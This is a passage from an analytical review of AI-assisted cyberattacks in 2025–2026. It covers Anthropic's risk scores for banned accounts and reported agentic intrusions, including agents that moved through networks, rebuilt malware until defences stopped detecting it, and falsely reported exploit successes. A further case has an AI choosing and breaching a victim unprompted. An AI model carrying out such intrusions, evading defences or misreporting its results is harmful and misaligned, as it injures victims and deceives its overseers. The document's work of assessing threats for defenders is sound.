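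| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of giving the requested help, and an interface that lets it act |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

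Claude itself grades the attacker's technical skill, using the prompts and the tools the attacker worked with.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead because they wanted to catch incomplete threats. For example, if somebody with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware but has no known victim, the account could get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. It would score 60, whereas multiplication would give zero. Anthropic's staff can use the score to decide which accounts deserve attention, but because it is a sum, a high score doesn't predict a successful attack.

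### Is the link between risk and later stages circular?

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique distinguished high-risk attackers nearly as well. However, the score probably depends partly on which techniques people asked about, which makes this result less informative. The grade for technical skill depends partly on how much expertise the work requires. Investigators also score the potential consequences, and an intruder deep inside a network can do more damage than someone whose script is unfinished.

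Guru and colleagues also write that lateral movement and similar activities "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". They may mean that the scoring formula gives extra points for these activities, or only that the accounts involved ended up with high scores. If the formula does give extra points, the finding is partly a result of how the scores are calculated.

They did test for one kind of circularity. Removing technical skill from the score barely changed the order of the 832 accounts (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order), so skill doesn't drive the ranking. But the score still included other points that may depend on what the attacker asked for. A better test would recalculate the scores using only evidence unrelated to the attack stage, such as links to known criminal groups, and check whether the lateral-movement accounts still scored higher.

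The circularity doesn't affect the counts of accounts, since Anthropic recorded 54 cases of lateral movement regardless of how it scored them. There are also good reasons to worry more about work inside a network, which has long required more skill. But the score is based on that judgement, so it can't be independent evidence for it.

### Why the ratings rose

Guru and colleagues say that the growth in medium- and high-risk accounts is concentrated among people who used AI for the most harmful activities, including lateral movement. But lateral movement can explain only part of that growth. Even if all 54 accounts that used AI for it were from the second half of the year, they would make up only about 13% of that half's 416 accounts, well below the 22.6-point rise. Guru and colleagues also found that later-stage activity remained a small, stable share over the year.

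Some of the rise may have come from better models. The vulnerability part of the score increases with the model's ability to help, and Anthropic released more capable versions of Claude during the year, including Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An attacker who made the same request in both halves of the year might have scored higher in the second. That would still be an increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had changed their aims.

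Sorting scores into tiers can also make a moderate change look large. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would move the share above the medium line from 33.5% to 56.1%. That rise is noticeable, but less dramatic than "1.7 times as many risky attackers". Average scores for each half would be easier to interpret.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual review of security breaches by the American telecommunications company, used almost the same accounts and found that less than 1% were high or critical risk. "Medium or higher" therefore nearly always means medium. Verizon describes the components of the rating slightly differently, so it may have used an earlier version of the score.

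### Why counting techniques no longer helps much

The number of techniques a banned account used was only weakly related to its risk score, although security teams have traditionally taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk (0.27 squared). The least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

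Anthropic attributes the similar counts to AI now supplying technical knowledge that attackers used to need themselves. But the study counts only the techniques for which people used Claude. A skilled attacker may need help with only a few difficult parts, while a beginner has to ask about everything, so the two could have similar counts but very different abilities. The selection of accounts may also have narrowed the gap in counts, since people who asked about only one or two techniques were less likely to leave enough detail for the study.

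The GTG-1002 spying campaign is the clearest example of how counting techniques can understate an attacker's risk. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the group's scaffold, which let Claude chain the techniques together.

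ATT&CK had no way to record whether an attacker used AI for advice or had it carry out the attack. Suppose two criminals break into the kitchen company. One asks a chatbot how to find the powerful accounts, does the work by hand, and returns a week later to ask how to reach the backups. The other gives an agent the goal and leaves it to work unsupervised. Both attacks might receive the same entries for account discovery and lateral movement, although the second criminal could attack twenty companies in the time the first needs for one.

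All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but the categories may still be incomplete because they don't capture how actions are connected. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the attack stages and describe how an AI makes decisions and links techniques. MITRE added AI-enabled techniques in October 2026, too late for the study. Even with such entries, investigators would need to record how many steps the agent took between human decisions, since the same label could cover a chain of three steps or thirty.

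Anthropic expects the scaffold to become the most durable way to tell dangerous attackers from the rest. This is plausible, but the study supports it mainly with the example of GTG-1002. Comparing many accounts with and without such scaffolds would give stronger evidence, and comparing them by interface is a poor substitute. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can act as an agent, but attackers who used only the chatbot had statistically similar risk profiles.

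### Do Claude's banned users resemble other attackers?

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an attack. For example, an attacker could write malware with Claude and then run an open-weight model inside the victim's network. Anthropic would classify that attacker as using AI only for preparation.

Some attackers who use Claude in the later stages of an attack may escape detection, because their requests can look like an administrator's. If Anthropic catches requests for malware more easily than these, its figures understate how much attackers use AI inside networks.

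Selecting accounts for detail could have the opposite effect. An agent in a real network leaves a long record of commands and results, while somebody who asks three vague questions about malware leaves very little. If 2% of all banned accounts used AI for lateral movement, and they were three times as likely as the others to leave enough detail, they would make up about 6% of the study, close to the 6.5% that Guru and colleagues found. Without data on the excluded accounts, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which error is larger.

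Even so, malware development was about ten times as common as lateral movement in the study. For the two to be equally common among all malicious users of Claude, Anthropic would have had to be at least ten times as likely to catch and classify an account that used Claude for malware as one that used it for lateral movement. That difference seems too large for selection alone to explain, so the order is probably right for Claude's malicious users in this period, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

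The changes between the two halves are less certain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher risk ratings. If Anthropic became better at spotting live intrusions, it would have found more of them even if attackers' behaviour had stayed the same. The classifiers also help calculate the impact part of the score, so changing them could alter the ratings as well as which accounts were chosen. Running the same version of the detection and scoring systems on both halves would remove much of this problem, but only for activity Anthropic still has on record.

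The study also measures what people tried to do, which may be very different from what they achieved. A person can ask for help with lateral movement and still fail because Claude refuses, the code doesn't work or the victim's defences block the attempt. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the 832 accounts belonged to attackers who broke into a real network, so readers can't calculate the number of AI-assisted intrusions from the 6.5%.

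### Verizon's comparison with real breaches

The AI findings in Verizon's report mostly don't independently confirm Anthropic's, because they draw on Anthropic's data. Anthropic supplied data on 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the period, then added the twelfth month for its own study. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that Verizon found a median of 15 techniques per attacker and Anthropic found 16.

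Verizon did a new analysis of the data to see whether AI had led attackers to unusual methods. It measured how common each technique was by counting the known malicious programs that MITRE lists as using it. The median AI-assisted observation involved a technique that 55 known programs already used. Less than 2.5% involved a technique that at most one known program used.

Attackers were therefore mostly using AI for techniques that defenders had seen many times. But the measure can't show a wholly new technique, because Anthropic had already sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing entries. It also doesn't account for speed, and a familiar method may be harder to stop when an agent carries it out in minutes. Verizon expects that defenders will have to keep up with faster attacks.

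Verizon's own records of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 provide a more independent comparison. They show how attackers first got in, but not whether those attackers used AI.

| Way in | Share of AI-assisted initial access techniques (Anthropic's data) | Share of real breaches (Verizon's data) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16%, same as the year before |
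| Exploiting software flaws | 32% | 31%, up from 20% |

Phishing was the most common AI-assisted way to break in, but its share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write better messages without making employees more likely to fall for them. Heavy use of AI at one stage of an attack therefore does not prove that the stage has become more effective. However, the number of phishing breaches could still have grown if other kinds of breach grew equally fast. Verizon's breach records also leave out fraud against individuals, where well-written messages might matter more.

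### What OpenAI and Google see

OpenAI publishes case studies but no comparable breakdown by attack stage. Its cases up to October 2025 show a broadly similar pattern, in which attackers used ChatGPT for tasks such as writing phishing messages and scripts. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. It says attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster.

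In November 2025, Google described state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China using AI at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported productivity gains mainly in reconnaissance, social engineering (manipulating people) and malware development. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, state-sponsored groups also used AI to support their activity after a break-in.

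These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because attackers as a group can use AI at every stage while using it mostly at the beginning. Google emphasizes reconnaissance more than Anthropic does, perhaps because the users and the products they choose differ. Many of Google's examples concern government-backed groups, which study their targets carefully, while four-fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused a programming tool. People who open a programming tool tend to want code, so malware would probably rank high in that study even if attackers in general used AI more for research.

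By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale application". It based this partly on incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The report supports Anthropic's view that attackers were using AI more seriously, but it has no comparable figures for each stage of an attack, so it can't confirm the shift towards later stages.

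Anthropic's study also ended just before the largest improvement in the relevant abilities. As of March 2026, no model had completed any of AISI's simulated network attacks. Attackers who rarely used AI for lateral movement that year may have seen little benefit in a model that lost track of its task after a dozen steps, and they have less reason to avoid using one now.

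## What did AI agents do in the real intrusions reported in 2026?

In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which ended in March 2026, few attackers used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. But reports published since September describe intrusions in which agents did much of this work. Anthropic followed a Russian-aligned spying campaign through its own account logs. An incident-response team investigated a company network that agents had breached in under ten hours. Google found a system for breaking into websites without human help, on a server that its operator had left exposed.

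### A Russian-aligned spying campaign

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran the most extensive one, spying mainly on Ukraine and its European supporters. Its targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone makers. One operator spoke Russian, and Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

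The group stole large amounts of data. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built. At a North African government technology authority, it took over the central account server and copied more than 300,000 national identity records.

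AI had a part in every stage. It researched targets, built the phishing operation and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also carried out parts of the intrusions directly, including collecting logins and moving between systems inside networks. When security products began to recognise the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Attackers normally have to put in more effort each time defenders learn to detect a tool, and Anthropic warns that this kind of automation could remove much of that effort.

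How closely people supervised the work is less clear. Anthropic says in one place that people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the automated workflows, and in another that the AI moved through networks "under the actor's direction". These statements could both be true if the phishing ran almost unattended and people supervised the intrusions more closely. Anthropic says that across its cyber cases in general, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

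According to Anthropic, the group targeted more than 20 organisations, including some that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20, but fewer are confirmed victims. The confirmed victims include at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi and the eight organisations that lost mail. Microsoft's July report supports the account of the hotel attacks, but not of the AI's role in them.

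### Criminals, students and a hacktivist

Other attackers in the same report left much of the work to agents. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one breach, they extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". In another, they started with one token stolen from a developer and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often gave the AI a general goal and did not understand the systems it was searching.

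The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic reports that they reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, but says only that they "claimed" to be able to control car charging for an energy company's customers.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents worked against targets worldwide, while its human members focused their hands-on work on victims in China. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

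Anthropic found that attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. These attackers could therefore do serious damage without the models that first completed AISI's simulated networks.

### A company network in under ten hours

Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion from the victim's side. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker used autonomous agents to breach an enterprise network within hours.

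*Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares Unit 42's report with the report's first version and MITRE's data. The agents carried out every step of the break-in in under ten hours, using more than 50 ATT&CK techniques but no zero-day. A Japanese account of the case, *AIエージェントを使ったサイバー攻撃、10時間未満にroot権限まで到達 Unit 42が実インシデントを分析* (三村, 2026), lists the theft of logins, abuse of the system that builds and releases the company's software, a takeover of its AI infrastructure, and root access (full control of a machine).

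Unit 42 estimated that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. The agents were at least 34 times as fast if that means two calendar weeks, or at least eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Calendar time matters more to defenders because it determines how many chances they have to notice the intruder. Working time better measures the labour the attacker saved.

There was some confusion about the extent of the harm. Unit 42 first called the case a ransomware attack, then corrected this the next day to say it was an intrusion, not ransomware. It now calls the case a "ransom attack". Cornelißen points out that ransomware locks a victim's systems, whereas a ransom demand needs only a threat. At the kitchen company, ransomware could stop both factories, while criminals could demand a ransom just by threatening to publish next year's designs.

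A person presumably chose the victim and started the agents, and the word "assisted" in Unit 42's title suggests that people may have done more. "Every step" is therefore best read as every technical step. Unit 42 is the only source for the intrusion. Other coverage, such as *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026), repeats its findings, and Cornelißen checked the report's consistency without access to the victim's records. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service called Frontier AI Defense.

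### exploit_agent

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on exploit_agent, a system that connects several AI models to automatically exploit newly patched flaws. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) outlines how it works. When the developers of a popular web application release a patch, the system compares the old and new code to find the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. The flaws are no longer zero-days, but many websites have not yet installed the patch.

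Google's evidence comes from the attackers' exposed server, which held the system, data stolen from victims, and separate scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. Web shells are small programs that let an attacker control a website remotely, and one script removed those left by rival attackers. Comments in Russian suggest that the author or operator spoke Russian, although Google named no group or state. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

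Google says the break-in ran without a person, but doesn't say that of any later stage. Data was later stolen, but the server also held conventional tools, so its contents alone don't prove that the agent stole it. People built the system, gave it access to AI models and apparently chose the kind of victim. They called it a "pilot" in a comment, so Google may have found an early trial.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. Without that number, or the number of failed attempts, nobody outside Google can judge how well it worked. No victim or second investigator has publicly confirmed the case. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system could go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person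 steering each step (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026).

### Two sets of campaigns from Unit 42

Unit 42 published two further studies in November. The first, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), concerns attackers who used Cairn, a free agent framework. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at 10 of them.

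People were running the operations, although the title emphasises autonomy. Ten out of 19 is not the AI's success rate, because Unit 42 could not link every operation to a target. Google also saw Cairn used in intrusions, including one against an American aerospace organisation. This confirms that attackers use the tool, but Google and Unit 42 may have seen different attackers.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes Unit 42's second set of campaigns. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September, against organisations in government, logistics, manufacturing and other sectors. The attackers first planted web shells through vulnerable web applications, then handed the intrusion to an agent. In one case, the agent then mapped the victim's cloud systems,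 website and databases.

In these campaigns the AI took over once the attackers were inside, whereas in exploit_agent it automated the break-in and its role afterwards is uncertain. Together the two reports cover most of an intrusion, but neither shows one system doing all of it. Unit 42 is the only source for these campaigns.

### Three servers and targets in Japan

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). The three operations behind them all had targets in Japan, but TrendAI found no evidence that they shared an operator, and they used AI to very different degrees.

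In October, one attacker divided work between 44 agents using CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that can automate an attack from reconnaissance to data theft. TrendAI found records of "validation activity" (checking whether a weakness is real) against at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. It also found a report on each organisation, all in the same format. The records don't show that the attacker broke into all 19 organisations, or that the agents carried out every stage the tool can automate.

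A person led the second operation, which lasted 24 days in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and tool writing. This attacker did steal data, including land and commercial records, Windows logins and email from one victim that had left a mapping server online with its default login. In the third operation, an experienced attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts during at least six campaigns between January and October.

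The most automated operation therefore has weaker evidence of harm than the one a person led, possibly because the automated activity was only weeks old when TrendAI reported it. Still, this difference is a good reason not to measure damage by the number of agents. TrendAI is the only source for all three cases, and it could not tell which AI models the attackers used.

### Spain and a European government entity

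Two other incidents have attracted attention, though the evidence for them is much thinner. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that an agent had searched a Spanish company's systems for weaknesses and then accessed files and data. An investigation was still under way, so findings on the agent's role and the extent of the harm were provisional.

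In October, attackers broke into a European government entity through PHP2Shell, a weakness in the software behind many websites. They reached password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, and the secrets that protect two-step logins. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports "signs of agentic AI use", but such signs are weak evidence that an AI carried out the intrusion.

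### What does "first" mean?

On 8 September, six days after Unit 42 published its ten-hour case, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who were moving from prompts to autonomous systems. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google had not yet observed a fully autonomous attack from end to end. In November, within ten weeks of its September statement, Google announced that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

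Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". This goes further than the Google sentence the article quotes, which covers only discovery and exploitation. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, also gave Information Age a more precise description. She called it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit, and using it to get into organisations.

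Each of the best-known claims covers a different part of an attack.

| Case | What the AI did without step-by-step direction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (reported November 2025) | Most of the work within each phase | Chose targets and approved the move to the next phase |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | The whole intrusion, including the choice of victim | Started a test, with no attack on the company in mind |
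| Unit 42's ten-hour breach (September 2026) | Every technical step | Presumably chose the victim and the goal |
| exploit_agent (November 2026) | Found the flaw, wrote the exploit and broke in | Built the system and apparently chose the kind of victim |

If "autonomous" means that no person directed the individual steps, the Hugging Face intrusion came before exploit_agent and went further. Google's claim can still be right, because it was about malicious users and nobody intended the Hugging Face intrusion as an attack. Unit 42's case is a stronger challenge to the claim. Its agents gained full control of machines, whereas Google has shown automation only up to the break-in. But Unit 42's agents used known weaknesses, while exploit_agent had to work out the flaw and write its own exploit.

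Anthropic's September report describes another possible predecessor. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, also ran agents that looked for flaws in working web applications and tried to exploit them without supervision. Anthropic doesn't say whether these agents got into any of the applications. The same person tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

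Google's claim to be first therefore holds only in the narrow form Vanderlee gave it, and only for what Google itself had seen. The order of the cases matters less to defenders than AI's new ability to carry out, without step-by-step direction, actions that people had to approve in GTG-1002. None of the malicious cases establishes that an AI picked its own victim, broke in, stole the data and demanded payment with no person involved after the start. Attackers may have little reason to let AI choose victims or handle the money, since these tasks take them little time.

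### Known weaknesses and free tools

Most of the intrusions began with a weakness that defenders could have fixed. The ten-hour breach needed no zero-day, exploit_agent worked from published patches, and one of the Japanese operations got in with a default login. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. TrendAI similarly wrote of its three cases that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

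The largest example is a campaign in August against users of PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. The attackers used language models to test known flaws and draw up lists of targets, and Information Age reports that they went after hundreds of organisations. PaperCut and the security firm GreyNoise have each published their own account of the campaign.

There are exceptions. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and it worked against at least four victims. The group with the two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. Some of these may not be real flaws, since the candidates from Anthropic's own searches also needed checking. But these attackers had less capable models than the ones that found flaws in browsers and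 operating systems.

Ordinary defences such as patches and strong passwords would still have stopped many of the attacks, but defenders have less time to put them in place. Suppose the kitchen company installs each patch 30 days after release. If attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If an agent needs only one day, the company is exposed for 29.

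Many attackers also no longer have to build a scaffold, which Anthropic's investigators said was the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign. Free frameworks made for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break in, now do much of that job. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes highly automated intrusions that used such frameworks. In November the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Markovic. The alert is official support for the claim that criminals use these tools. Otherwise, that claim comes mainly from companies that sell protection against them.

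### How fast were the agents?

The reported intrusions were fast. Besides the ten-hour breach and the three-hour takeover of a cloud system, Google described attackers whose agents compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of logins in under six hours (the figure is from ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Investigators and journalists pick out the fastest cases, so these times are weak evidence of how long a typical intrusion takes.

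Unit 42's second set of campaigns gives a more direct measure of speed. In one intrusion, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. Faisal reports a median gap of 23.9 seconds when a person was in control. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the agent seems to have been roughly twice as fast, a much smaller difference than that between ten hours and two weeks. The rest of an agent's advantage probably comes from working without breaks, running several tasks at once and needing less time to understand an unfamiliar system.

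Another of these campaigns lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At one command every 10.5 seconds, 8,000 commands would take about 23 hours, so an agent working at a similar pace would have been idle for most of the 12 days, perhaps because it was waiting for a person. In that case, a faster model would have shortened the campaign very little.

Speed also lets one person attack more victims. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, about four a day, and reached 48 systems. There may be fewer than 48 victims, since one organisation can have many systems. VULONE, a small security vendor, is the only source for these numbers.

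### Careless intruders and false successes

The attackers left a lot of evidence. The intruder in the ten-hour attack left the victim an 80-page audit of its security. Agents in Unit 42's later campaigns wrote section headings and notes about their reasoning into their scripts, which few human intruders would do. Google says the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and that the traces they leave make them easier to catch.

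This pattern partly results from how investigators find cases. Google and TrendAI both learned about attackers from servers the attackers had left unsecured. An attacker who secures the server and tells the agent to write plain scripts is less likely to appear in a report. The published cases therefore show that many AI-driven intrusions are noisy, but not that all of them are. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

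Agents also made mistakes that a person would probably have caught sooner. In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, the security firm Hunt.io describes an agent that wrongly reported a successful exploit. The claim passed into the instructions for later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the system kept giving agents work as if the exploit had succeeded. Claude had also made false claims of success in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people checked the results before acting on them.

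Errors of this kind waste an attacker's money and create more activity for defenders to notice. But Hunt.io confirmed that the same operator still compromised real systems, including gaining administrative access to a university's campus-card system. Hunt.io is the only source for this case. The operator resembles VULONE's closely enough that the two firms may have been looking at the same person, so the reports shouldn't count as separate cases without further evidence.

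Failed exploits also take up defenders' time. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for two PHP flaws appeared within days of the patches' release on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them, but security teams still had to find out which ones worked.

### The cases side by side

"None known" in the last column means that the public account depends on the organisation in the second column.

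| Case | Who observed it, and how | Latest stage reached | What the AI did | What people did | Harm | Confirmed by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic, from account logs | Data theft | Phishing, parts of the intrusions, sorting stolen data | Chose targets, refined the workflows | Mail from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records | Microsoft, for the hotel attacks but not the use of AI |
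| Ten-hour breach | Cruz and colleagues at Unit 42, from an investigation of the intrusion | Full control of machines, then extortion | Every technical step | Presumably chose the victim and goal | Stolen logins, a ransom attack without ransomware | None known |
| exploit_agent | Google Threat Intelligence Group, from an exposed server | Break-in by the AI, data theft by unclear means | Found patched flaws, wrote and ran exploits | Built the system, role after entry unclear | Stolen data, number of victims undisclosed | None known |
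| Cairn operations | Unit 42 | Data retrieval | Worked as agents in the intrusions | Ran the 25 operations | Access or data retrieval at 10 organisations | Google saw the same tool in other intrusions |
| Web-shell campaigns | Dekel and Fakterman at Unit 42 | Mapping of internal systems, in the best-described case | Took over after the first access | Gained the first access | Intrusions in several sectors, losses unclear | None known |
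| CyberStrikeAI | TrendAI, from an exposed server | Checking weaknesses | Divided the work between 44 agents | Unclear | At least 19 organisations probed, breaches unconfirmed | None known |
| Spanish company | Press report by Fadilpašić | Access to files and data | Reportedly scanned and entered | Unclear | Extent unclear | Investigation under way in September |
| European government entity | Press report by The Hacker News | Access to login secrets | Unclear, signs of an agent | Unclear | Exposed password hashes and login secrets | None known |

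## Have cyberattacks increased because of AI?

Investigators choose which intrusions to publish, so national figures are needed to show whether attacks have become more common. By early December 2026, British officials were describing a rise in attacks that used AI, and Japanese companies were reporting far more data breaches than in the spring. Both increases are probably real, but neither country's figures show how many of the extra attacks would have happened without AI.

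### What an AI effect would look like

Measuring AI's effect on the number of cyberattacks requires a count of attacks, a way to tell which of them used AI, and an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. Suppose a country records 100 break-ins in March, none of them with AI, and 150 in October, 90 of them with AI. The total rose by only 50, so in at least 40 of the 90 cases AI probably just replaced older tools. If the monthly total had already been rising by five each month, 35 of the 50 additional break-ins would have happened anyway, leaving 15 that could be attributed to AI.

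Better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks, even when attackers have changed nothing. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI has published 102 internet addresses and other traces connected with ARTEX, the attack framework described earlier. Organisations that search for these traces will find AI-assisted attacks that they had missed or had blamed on a person, which will raise the count. Searching older records for the same traces would correct for this.

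More reporting has a similar effect. After a month of headlines about breaches, a company may report a suspicious login that it would previously have ignored.

Patching can make cyberattacks seem to be increasing. Staff who install an urgent patch often check whether attackers have already used the flaw, and may find a break-in from months earlier. A faulty update can also take a system down, which may look like an attack at first. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, mentions the outages that hit Microsoft and several federal agencies in November. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

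### Patches rose first

On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a rare joint statement. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the agencies warned that advanced models would probably increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. That warning was a forecast, but the agencies also said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient.

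By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI sped up the search for flaws (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*).

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

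Because they use the words "comparable" and "corresponding", the two statements rule out only a surge in attacks on the scale of the surge in patches. Both would still be true if patches had tripled and attacks had grown by a fifth.

In the year to 31 August 2026, Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to its annual review, as reported in The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). That is about 153 reports and 28 supported cases a month. By the NCSC's account, AI-assisted attacks began to rise just after this period, so comparing these averages with figures for the autumn would show how large the rise was.

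Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% of them had links to hostile states. A similar breakdown by use of AI would be more useful for judging whether AI has increased cyberattacks.

### Japan's October

Japan has the most detailed public figures. Companies there must tell the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, when they have leaked, or may have leaked, personal data. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts the reports that involve unauthorised access. The daily rates here are calculated from its monthly totals.

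| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was more than nine times April's. It was about 15 times the average for the previous financial year, when companies made 1,256 reports in total, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). But reports were already growing by about 13% a month between April and September. If that growth had continued, companies would have made about 176 reports in the first 16 days of October. They made 830, which is 4.7 times as many.

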